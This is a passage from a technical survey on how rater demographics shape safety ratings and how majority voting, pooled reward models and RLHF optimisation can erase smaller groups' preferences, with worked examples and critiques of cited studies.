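| CREHate | 1,000 | 5.6% | Yes | 0.727 |
| Severity | 1,400 | 1.6% | Yes | 0.111 |

Demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average across all eight and about 4.5% across those six. D3 has so many raters that even a 0.8% reduction was highly statistically significant.

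These percentages refer to differences between raters, which are only part of the variation in ratings. In the DICES model described earlier, rater terms accounted for about 28% of the total variation, so explaining 5% of the differences between raters would account for about 1.4% of the variation in individual ratings.

The figures probably understate how much groups differ, because the model shifts a group's ratings by the same amount on every item. It can represent a group being stricter in general, but not a group objecting to different items. In DIVE, Black raters gave higher harm scores on average but unanimously passed the image whose prompt used the n-word, and a single shift cannot represent both. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of items would be unsafe to only one of four broad cultural groups.

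Other estimates of the variance explained are also low. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that raters' characteristics explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation in ratings across ten datasets, while differences between texts explained up to 70%. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of election-related posts, the reported association with ideology corresponds to about 3% of the variance in hate-speech labels, and the association with political affiliation corresponds to 0.5% of the variance in conspiracy labels. But in the American National Election Studies, a political survey, personal characteristics explained more than 70% of the variance in responses.

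### Missing interactions, or too little data?

The interactions with cultural zone were significant only in D3; DIVE's result (p = 0.045) was not significant after correction for multiple tests. D3 has the most ratings of the eight datasets and is the only one whose designers balanced gender and age within each zone. The first part of DICES has about 1/36 as many raters as D3, so the standard error of a similar comparison would be about six times as large.

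The other seven results are not good evidence that interactions are absent. If there were none, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but six of the seven are below 0.15. Fisher's method combines the seven into a single test of the hypothesis that none of these datasets has interactions, and gives a p-value of about 0.007. This is only suggestive, because tests of this kind tend to give p-values that are too small when a model adds many terms and has few raters.

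If the interactions exist, the smaller datasets contained too little data to estimate them usefully. In six of the seven datasets, adding the interactions worsened the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. But in D3 they reduced the variance between raters by a further 3%, nearly four times the reduction from age and gender alone. An attribute whose effect changes direction between cultures would produce this pattern.

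These tests concern how gender, age or ethnicity combines with culture. D3 has no data on ethnicity, and none of the models included an interaction between gender and ethnicity, so the results don't show whether Black women's ratings differ from what the two main effects predict.

### Knowing the person instead of the group

Scepticism about using demographics to predict ratings developed from a 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues. They trained a model on 111,780 labels from 5,002 raters in the toxicity collection to predict each person's labels. The model had a shared part for processing comments and a separate output layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled raters among groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes, so the extra layers no longer carried demographic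 information.

The table shows the results for gender as macro F1 scores out of 100. Macro F1 takes into account both missed labels and false alarms, and gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight.

| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences between models was significant, for gender or for any other attribute. The results for nonbinary people are especially uncertain because there were only 23 in the sample. The test was also demanding, because the model had already learned from each rater's earlier labels and group membership could help only if it added information beyond those labels.

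A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on five tasks with 2,614 raters in total, and tested it on people whose ratings it had never seen. The model received either the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an identifying number for the rater.

When the same raters appeared in training and testing, the four attributes improved predictions, but the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the test used new raters, adding the attributes to the text barely improved predictions.

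The discrepancy arose because the four attributes had improved predictions mainly for raters whose combination of them was unique, with no consistent gain for common combinations. A unique combination identified a single rater, which let the model learn that person's rating habits. Recording more attributes makes more raters identifiable in this way, so a detailed profile can seem to reveal a group's views when it reveals only one person's.

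The failure with new raters is weaker evidence that groups don't differ. In DICES, one of the five tasks, the cells are tiny, so once the researchers had set some raters aside for testing, the model had little data from which to learn how a cell differs from the rest.

*Who and What?* compares demographics with other characteristics of raters. The researchers fitted multilevel models with up to 5,264 possible effects, using a prior that pulls small or uncertain effects almost to zero. In two of their four datasets, no characteristic of the rater had a clear effect on its own. In the toxicity collection, only two had a clear effect in all three random samples they analysed. Both were attitudes to the particular comment: whether the rater was fine with seeing it, and whether they thought it should be removed.

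These attitudes are so close to the toxicity rating that it would be surprising if they didn't predict it. They are also of little use for predicting a new rating, since a company would have to ask the rater about each comment. Moral concern for protecting vulnerable people, which had a clear effect in both halves of D3, is more informative because researchers can measure it once for each rater. The strong prior would probably remove demographic effects as small as those in the eight safety datasets, whether or not they were real.

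### The case for finer groups

Single attributes may predict ratings poorly because they are too coarse. Orlikowski and colleagues raised this possibility about their own 2023 result, noting that being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, gave a model each rater's full combination of recorded attributes, such as education, politics, age, gender and race. Training moved the profiles of raters who gave the same label closer together and those of raters who disagreed further apart. With its best text encoder, the component that turns text into numbers, the model scored far higher than one that used only the text, but its advantage was much smaller with two other encoders. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

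| Text encoder | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with profile | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.710 |

Most of the large gain with Sentence-BERT reflects how badly the text-only model did with that encoder. That model was also trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones. The remaining gain of about 3 points for toxicity may be real, but the gain of about 1 point for hate speech is smaller than the variation between runs.

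Zhang and Çöltekin used different texts for training and testing, but raters could appear in both. A detailed profile could therefore have identified an individual rater, as in *Beyond Demographics*. They also did not compare full profiles with single attributes in the same model, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from combining attributes.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Allowing the traits to interact raised this to 6.9%, in a model with 24 predictors. But 24 random predictors would, on average, explain about 24% of the differences between 100 people. If those differences make up 28% of the variance in ratings, as they do in DICES, chance alone would explain 6.8% of the total. Without a test on new raters, the rise is therefore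 weak evidence that the traits interact.

*Who and What?* offers better evidence because its models include rater terms. In a collection of hate-speech ratings, neither age nor ideology had a clear effect alone, but their interaction did. Older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. In D3, the researchers found interactions involving country, age and socioeconomic status, including an age effect specific to Egypt. However, when they fitted the D3 model separately to two random halves of the raters, only about half of all the effects they found appeared in both.

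Other work suggests that groups differ mainly on certain items. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity ratings to ethnicity and gender, even where few raters came from the groups concerned. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes group-specific safety rules, which apply mainly to items on which the groups disagree. The paper warns against using these rules to predict an individual's decisions.

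The evidence for intersectional effects is better than the sceptical experiments alone suggest, but most of it comes from combinations that include age, politics or country. Few datasets have enough people to test gender and ethnicity together, and no study here shows that knowing a rater's intersectional subgroup lets a model predict their ratings well.

### Language models in place of missing raters

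When a subgroup has no raters, a developer might ask a language model to supply the missing ratings. The result depends partly on whether the developer asks it to predict one person's rating, which runs into all the problems above, or to estimate the group's average, which avoids some of them.

*From Fallback to Frontline* makes the strongest case for the second use. The researchers asked models what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would find a comment toxic. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. An average of so few labels depends heavily on who gives them, while a model's estimate varies little.

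But three to five labels is a low standard. On a comment that divides a group evenly, their average typically misses the true percentage by 22 to 29 points, and ten raters would reduce the error to about 16. More labels reduce it further, but asking the same model again hardly helps, because most of its remaining error is bias. The groups in this test were also large and defined by gender alone. The researchers expect models to do worse on rare and intersectional groups, for which they consider human raters essential.

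Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group has produced worse results. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, comparing the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of each group chose. Without a demographic prompt, the models matched White and college-educated raters best.

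Eleven of the models came in two versions, a base version trained only to predict text and a version further trained to follow instructions. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt improved the base versions' match with every group's ratings. For the instruction-trained versions, it improved the match with White raters and men but worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women, most of all on offensiveness. The next table shows, on a scale of 0 to 100, how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings were from the average and how far the profile moved the instruction-trained models' ratings.

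| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Asian raters | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| White raters | −1.8 | −2.6 |

Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the prompt raised the models' offensiveness ratings as if women were more easily offended. For Black raters, the prompt shifted the models' ratings in the right direction but too far. A shift of that size would still have improved the match if the models had started from the true average, so their ratings were probably too high before the prompt. Across models and profiles, the more the prompt raised offensiveness ratings, the more it worsened the match, with a correlation of −0.93.

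Combining gender and race in the profile did not make the model's predictions more accurate. On offensiveness, where a perfect match scores 1, the profile lowered the score by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about 35% of the model's probability one step further from the real ratings. The drop for Black women was the largest in the study, but smaller than the drops for Black raters and women added together. It is also less certain than the drops for larger groups, because each comment had only about eight ratings, so the comparison for Black women must often have relied on one person.

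More detail in the prompt doesn't reliably help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks with five small models. For toxicity, which had eight attributes, including LGBTQ status and political affiliation in the prompt raised one model's agreement with human raters from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. No model did best with all eight attributes, and on politeness four of the five did best with no profile.

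The gain on toxicity is probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best of 255 combinations on the same data they used to measure it. The comparison also favors pairs over the full profile, because the best pair was chosen from 28 and there is only one set of all eight attributes. But selection can't be the whole reason short profiles won, because the best pair also beat all 28 sets of six and all 70 sets of four. The pattern did not hold everywhere, since one model did best on sentiment with five attributes.

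Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four cultural groups by their positions on two scales of values, and used models to predict whether most raters in each group would call an item unsafe. They trained two small models on the task and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On DICES and CREHate, the models did better than a rule that labelled everything unsafe. On D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups, they did no better than that rule for two of the groups.

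Models did somewhat better at a more modest task, separating items that all groups considered safe from items that only one group considered unsafe. The better model reached an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for labelling every item as disputed. The advantage is small, but it could help a company decide which items to show to more people.

Most of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may predict small groups' ratings better. In experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues with models from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models matched human ratings better overall, but adding a demographic profile helped them no more than it helped smaller ones. A developer who wants to use a newer model for a missing cell would still need ratings from members of that cell to check it. Spreading those ratings over many items is enough to reveal a consistent bias,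 but checking the model's prediction for one disputed item takes as many raters as measuring the group's opinion directly.

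## How combining feedback removes minority preferences

A trained model may not reflect a small group's preferences even when the company has recruited enough people from that group to know what they prefer. Developers combine everyone's judgements, usually by taking a majority vote on each item or by fitting one reward model to all the comparisons. Minority-preference erasure happens when the combined label or score no longer reflects what a smaller group wanted.

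Suppose two groups compare responses A and B. The larger group makes up 80% of raters, and its members choose A with a probability of 0.9. Members of the smaller group choose A with a probability of 0.1. Across the whole pool, the share of choices that go to A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

### Majority votes

If one randomly chosen rater judges the pair, B still wins about a quarter of the time. Under majority vote, B wins 17% of the time with three raters, 11% with five and 2% with 15. Companies add raters to make labels more reliable, but here the extra raters make the label more likely to match the larger group's view. Small panels often include no one from a small group, and on larger panels the other raters outvote its members.

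Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured how much disagreement majority votes hide in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A majority label drops at least one of the three answers on each disputed post, so majority voting removes at least 16% of all answers before training.

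In the test set, 43% of the disputed posts split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". Raters also marked the words that justified their labels, and 73% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts had marked substantially overlapping words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but classified them differently. But HateXplain has no demographic information on raters, so the study can't show that the outvoted raters belonged to any particular group. With three raters per post, one person's carelessness may also explain some of the splits.

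A language model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. On another 29% of disputed posts, it gave the outvoted rater's answer. It therefore gave the majority answer twice as often as the outvoted rater's, the same ratio as the 2-to-1 vote, so it favoured majority answers no more than a randomly chosen rater would. The paper reports roughly 70% agreement with the majority, but that figure seems to count every prediction that did not match the outvoted rater.

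The clearer loss was information about which posts raters disagreed on. When this model was wrong about a post that split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 71%. On such errors, a model trained on the share of raters who chose each label averaged 65%, and a model with a separate output for each rater averaged 50%. Neither was more accurate than this model on disputed posts, but accuracy was measured against the majority label, so preserving the minority's answer would not have raised it.

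In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) describe how outvoted raters may matter most when a post targets a small group. Few of the post's raters are likely to belong to that group, so the majority label can hide the judgement of the people the post might harm. Knowing raters' demographics and their answers to a survey about online content helped to predict individual ratings. In the toxicity collection, it reduced the average prediction error from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a five-point scale.

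Choosing a single winning answer can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A reward model that learns to prefer one date will score the other lower, though both are reasonable.

To look for such cases, the researchers had 20 Malaysian participants judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Each prompt had three participants, who could accept as many responses as they liked. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing one winner would have discarded at least one of them.

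That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The discarded responses also had majority support, so they were not minority preferences. The study does show that forced choices lose information, since a rater who must pick A or B cannot record that both are fine.

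### Items that only one group finds unsafe

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* comes closer to measuring what a group loses. The researchers sorted countries into four cultural quadrants using two scales of values, and looked for items that people in only one quadrant would probably call unsafe. All five raters in one quadrant marked a D3 post about the Roman Catholic Church as harmful, but none of the eight in another did, so a majority vote among these 13 people would label the post safe.

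For each quadrant with at least three ratings of an item, the researchers calculated the probability H that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. They first treated every possible rate of "unsafe" answers as equally likely, then updated on the ratings. A quadrant's score is its own H multiplied by 1 − H for every other quadrant. An item counts if one quadrant scores above 0.5.

| Dataset | Items compared | Unsafe to one quadrant only |
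|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES, first part | 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% |
| D3 | 4,453 | 10.9% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the overall rate to about 3%, partly because the lower threshold requires so little evidence. If two of a quadrant's three raters call an item unsafe, H is 0.69, so the item counts at 0.5 as long as the other quadrants clearly consider it safe. It would no longer count if one of those two raters changed their mind. The 0.7 threshold excludes such items, so 3% is the safer estimate of firm disagreements, though it also misses real disagreements on items with few ratings.

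A pooled vote would still flag some of these items. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters in one quadrant called a post about Uganda harmful, compared with one of five in another, so a vote among all 20 would label it harmful by 12 to 8. A quadrant's judgement is at risk of being outvoted when its raters are outnumbered. The first part of DICES covers only two quadrants, so "unsafe to one quadrant only" there just means that the two disagreed.

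### One score for everyone

Developers can avoid majority votes by giving the reward model every individual comparison. In the example of the two groups, the fitted lead of A over B is log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05 points, which reproduces the pooled rate of 74%. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the same result for any number of groups. The best fit is the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplied. (With three or more responses, there may be no set of scores that reproduces these averages exactly, and the model settles for the closest.)

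A reward model fitted only to the larger group would give A a lead of 2.20 points, and one fitted only to the smaller group would give B the same lead. The smaller group's comparisons have cut A's lead by more than half. Taking majority votes before fitting would remove much of this influence. A's lead would be 1.60 points with three raters per vote and 3.80 with 15.

### How training turns a lead into a near-certainty

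The smaller group loses most of its remaining influence when developers use the scores to train the language model. The objective described at the start subtracts a penalty for drift, whose weight, written τ there, is usually called β. Suppose that the earlier model was equally likely to write A or B, and let a be the probability that the trained model writes A. Apart from a constant, the objective is

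1.05a − β × [a log(2a) + (1 − a) log(2(1 − a))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives the odds of A to B:

a / (1 − a) = e^(1.05/β) = (0.74/0.26)^(1/β)

The last two columns of the table show how often a member of each group would choose the model's response over the alternative.

| β | Odds of A to B | Responses that are B | Suits the larger group | Suits the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
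| Before training | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 26% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8.1 to 1 | 11% | 81% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 35,000 to 1 | 0.003% | 90% | 10% |

The model writes A and B as often as raters chose them when β = 1, but would write B about once in 35,000 responses when β = 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, and it also applies to direct preference optimisation. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the pooled preference to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one response and β is 0.1, the trained model produces that response 99.9999% of the time.

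This happens even though the reward model in the example reproduces the pooled choices perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. They stress that it doesn't depend on a faulty reward model, whereas earlier explanations, including the one in *MaxMin-RLHF*, attributed the problem to using a single reward for people who disagree. With no penalty, the best-scoring model writes the majority's response every time, even if the majority is only 51%. With β = 0.01, it would write that response about 98% of the time.

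In the example, averaging reduces the smaller group's influence to roughly its share of the raters, and optimisation then removes nearly all of what remains. Averaging still matters because it determines which response optimisation favours. But a more accurate reward model of the pool's preferences would not prevent this second loss.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because training still moves the model towards a biased target. The result also depends on the model before training. If that model favoured B by 100 to 1, the trained model would still favour B by about 35 to 1 at β = 1, but would favour A by about 350 to 1 at β = 0.1. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

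Both papers propose changing the penalty. The usual penalty rewards the model both for writing what the earlier model would have written and for varying its responses. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight, so developers can increase variety without tying the model more closely to its earlier version. If the weight on variety is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give each response, it reproduces the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues derive a similar term. In their experiments, it reduced the distance between the trained model's responses and the reward model's preferences by 29% for one language model and 41% for another, so more than half of the distance remained in both cases.

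Matching the raters' split is not always desirable. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a compromise, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. They suspect this was partly due to noise in their data. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and if much of the disagreement was random error, favouring the majority removes mistakes. Matching the split can also be the wrong goal for safety. If A contains a slur that only the smaller group recognises, a model that writes A 74% of the time still exposes them to it in most conversations. Matching the split makes more sense for matters of taste or opinion, where people can tolerate the answer they like less.

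### The bounds in *MaxMin-RLHF*

Chakraborty and colleagues prove two lower bounds on how badly a pooled reward fits a group. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness. Let φ* be the list of weights fitted to everybody, and φᵤ the list fitted to group u alone. Their Lemma 1 states that

‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / (4D)

The left side is the distance between the two lists of weights. On the right, ηᵤ is the group's share of the feedback and D is an upper limit on the size of any response's list of features. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It equals the distance between u's preferences and those of some other group j, minus the distance from j to the next most distant group. For a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference in their probabilities of choosing A.

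The proof has two steps. First, the pooled preference is a weighted average in which group u has a share of ηᵤ, so it differs from the group's own preference by at least ε(1 − ηᵤ). Second, choice probabilities change only gradually as the weights change, so the weights that produce these two preferences must differ by at least ε(1 − ηᵤ)/(4D).

In the example, ε is 0.8 because the only two groups differ by 0.8. For the smaller group, ε(1 − ηᵤ) is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which equals the distance between its 10% preference for A and the pooled 74%. For the larger group, it is 0.16. If each response has one feature, equal to 1 for A and −1 for B, then D is 1 and the lemma guarantees a difference in weights of at least 0.16 for the smaller group. The actual difference is 1.62, about ten times as large.

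Theorem 1 extends the argument to the trained language model. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much worse the pooled model does than a model trained for group u, when the group's own reward is used to judge both:

alignment gap ≥ λ × ε(1 − ηᵤ) / (64β²LD²)

λ is small when some combination of features hardly varies between responses, so that changing its weight barely affects the scores. L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that a trained model gives any response, so the theorem also assumes that no response gets probability zero.

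The published proof shows that the gap depends on the square of the distance in Lemma 1, but then mistakenly squares only the lemma's denominator. Squaring the numerator too gives ε²(1 − ηᵤ)², which is never larger than the published numerator and makes the guarantee weaker. For the smaller group in the example, 0.64 becomes 0.41.

The bound is also far too loose to indicate the size of the gap. A weaker penalty shrinks the β² in the denominator, but it also makes some responses extremely improbable, which makes L enormous and the bound tiny. At β = 0.1, the theorem's lower bound on the smaller group's gap is less than a billionth of a point. The actual gap is about 2.2 points, nearly everything the group stood to gain.

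Chakraborty and colleagues call Theorem 1 an impossibility result. It rules out a pooled reward that leads to the best possible model for every group when one group's preferences are distinct from the rest. Both bounds assume unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. They also assume that one group is further from group j than any other group is. If two groups tie for furthest, ε is zero and the bounds guarantee nothing.

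Despite this result, a single model might still serve a small group adequately, because both groups might be satisfied with a third response. Separate reward models might not be enough, because a company that releases one chatbot still has to decide how it should respond when the rewards conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues make this point, and propose training for the group served worst.

Their experiments illustrate the theory by using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups of users. One group preferred answers that a schoolchild could understand, and the other preferred answers for specialists. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

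| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at a ratio of 2:1, the reward model predicted the smaller group's preferences no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. At 10:1, its predictions were worse than guessing. The simulation shows that pooling can have this effect, but real groups rarely have such opposite preferences.

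Another simulation, in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), gave each of 60 artificial raters a preference for concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, while separate models for automatically identified clusters predicted 67.9%. The paper attributes the difference to majorities dominating minorities, but the groups were equal in size, with 20 raters each, so the result is better evidence that conflicting preferences are hard to fit with one score than that small groups fare worse.

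### Models trained on different groups' labels

If pooling discards what is distinctive about a group, a model trained only on that group's labels should predict its members better. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people. Raters saw pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, and judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one but not the other. The researchers trained their models on new answers from 1,000 people, combined with older data.

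The next table gives balanced accuracy, which counts both possible answers equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trained on labels from | Tested on non-White raters | Tested on White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| Everyone | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The model trained on non-White raters' labels was the worst of the three at predicting those raters' labels. For gender, age and politics, training on a group's own labels also gave no consistent advantage, although models trained on different groups did behave differently. One likely reason is limited data, with only about 1,600 White raters and 1,000 non-White raters. When data is limited, adding other people's labels can improve predictions for a group more than the differences in their views worsen them, as with the pooling discussed earlier.

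The labels are also a poor test of erasure. Most of the older data recorded only what raters thought the average American would say, so the models learned those guesses instead of raters' own opinions. Differences between groups can reverse depending on which is measured. People aged 38 and over were less likely than younger raters to accept unequal treatment themselves, but more likely to think the average American would accept it.

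Lerner and colleagues then combined the models for different groups by giving each model one vote, so that a group's influence no longer depended on how many labels it supplied. They compared this ensemble with the pooled model on 24 intersections of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble did significantly better on nine and significantly worse on none. For the smallest intersection, non-White Republican women aged 38 and over, balanced accuracy rose from 44.7% to 54.8%.

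That intersection contains five people. The significance tests compare 20 random divisions of the same data, so they don't account for how another five women might have answered. It is also unclear whether equal votes caused the improvement. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points for White raters and 4.0 points for non-White raters, whereas restoring a neglected minority's influence should have helped the minority more. Combining several models often improves predictions because their errors partly cancel. A comparison with an ensemble trained on random groups of raters would show how much of the gain came from combining models.

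### Disagreement with no preference behind it

Everything so far treats a vote for B as a sign that somebody prefers B. Ghafouri and colleagues object that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference, in which case removing them may lose nothing. They compared pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated very similar prompts, or the same prompt and response twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

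PRISM contained 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical exchanges with the same model. The researchers judged that 25 of these showed no real attitude. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot and emphasised different things each time. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings in PRISM reflect no real attitude.

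In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. This helps to explain why leaving out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority judgements about harm. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, leaving out inconsistent raters could remove lenient raters as well as unreliable ones.

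The objection matters for small groups because a minority preference and random noise can produce the same votes. In the example, 26% of votes went to B because a fifth of raters strongly preferred it. B would also get 26% if 48% of raters always chose A and the other 52% picked at random. In that case no rater would prefer B, so a model that never wrote B would not erase anyone's preference.

Random answers are a less convincing explanation for a difference between groups. If a similar share of people in every group answers at random, the groups will look more alike on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so there is no sign that small groups are especially unreliable. But in a group with only a few raters, random answers can easily produce a large difference by chance.

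Filtering out inconsistent raters can do more damage in a small group than in a large one. If a filter keeps half of all raters, regardless of group, a group of five has a 19% chance of being left with one person or nobody. Repeating some comparisons is a less harmful way to check consistency. If a fifth of raters strongly prefer B, 65% of those who choose B will choose it again, compared with 50% if they were picking at random. Within that fifth, the figure would be 90%, so a few repeated comparisons per person could show whether the group has a preference that combining feedback could remove.

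## Reward models with terms for raters and groups

A standard reward model cannot distinguish a small group's preferences from everyone else's because its training data do not record who made each choice. If developers add raters' identities and attributes to the data, they can give the model terms for raters and groups, like those in multilevel models of ratings.

### A preference model with four kinds of term

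Suppose every response has a few measurable features, such as how long or how cautious it is. A rater's score for a response is then a weighted sum:

score = sum of (rater's weight on each feature × amount of that feature)

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability. As Liu and colleagues show, fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A mixed-effects version splits each rater's weights into four parts:

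rater's weights = shared weights + attribute terms + cell term + individual term

In this invented example, response A is one unit more cautious than response B and otherwise identical.

| Term | Who has it | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Everyone | 0.5 |
| Attribute | Women | +0.2 |
| Attribute | Members of the minority | +0.3 |
| Cell | Minority women | −0.6 |
| Individual | One particular minority woman | +0.4 |

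The shared and attribute terms alone would give a typical minority woman a weight of 1.0 and a 73% chance of choosing A. The cell term lowers her weight to 0.4 and her chance to 60%. The woman in the last row likes caution more than most of her cell does, so her weight is 0.8 and her chance of choosing A is 69%. Without a cell term, the model could still match her choices by changing her individual term, but that would not improve its predictions for a new member of the cell.

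Only the sum of the four parts affects the probabilities, so many different splits fit the choices equally well. To settle on one, analysts assume that the attribute, cell and individual terms each come from a normal distribution centred on zero. They then maximise

sum of log P(each recorded choice) − A/(2σ_a²) − C/(2τ²) − U/(2σ_u²)

where A, C and U are the sums of the squared attribute, cell and individual terms, and σ_a², τ² and σ_u² are the variances of those terms. When most members of a cell depart from the prediction in the same direction, one cell term usually costs less than many individual terms, so the difference goes to the cell. Analysts estimate the variances separately, either by averaging over the possible values of the terms or by finding which variances best predict choices left out of the fit.

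As with ratings, the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons. Suppose the weight on caution has a standard deviation of 0.2 between cells and 0.5 between members of a cell. Each person makes 20 comparisons between responses one unit apart, with choices split about evenly. The sampling variance of one person's weight is then 1/(20 × 0.25) = 0.2, and the variance of a ten-person average is (0.25 + 0.2)/10 = 0.045. For a cell of ten, the earlier shrinkage formula retains 0.04/(0.04 + 0.045), or 47%, of the cell's departure. Ten times as many comparisons from the same people would raise this to 60%, while ten times as many people would raise it to 90%.

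Real reward models have too many features for this to work directly. The final layer of a small language model such as LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 numbers for each response, and 20 choices are too few to estimate a personal weight for each number. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes learning a short list of features from everyone's comparisons and giving each person a weight on each feature. Raters only have to choose between responses, without explaining their criteria. Adding a new person only requires fitting their short list of weights.

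Marketing researchers have long used similar models for shoppers, whose purchase histories are also short. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares the standard version, which draws each shopper's weights from a population distribution, with a pretrained prediction model on yogurt purchases. The pretrained model had its largest advantage for shoppers with 10 to 40 purchases, where the standard model's shrinkage most distorted the estimates for people with unusual tastes. Many raters supply a similar number of comparisons.

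*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. The features in its model only record which chatbot wrote a response, so each chatbot has a shared score and adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The model has no cell or individual terms. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

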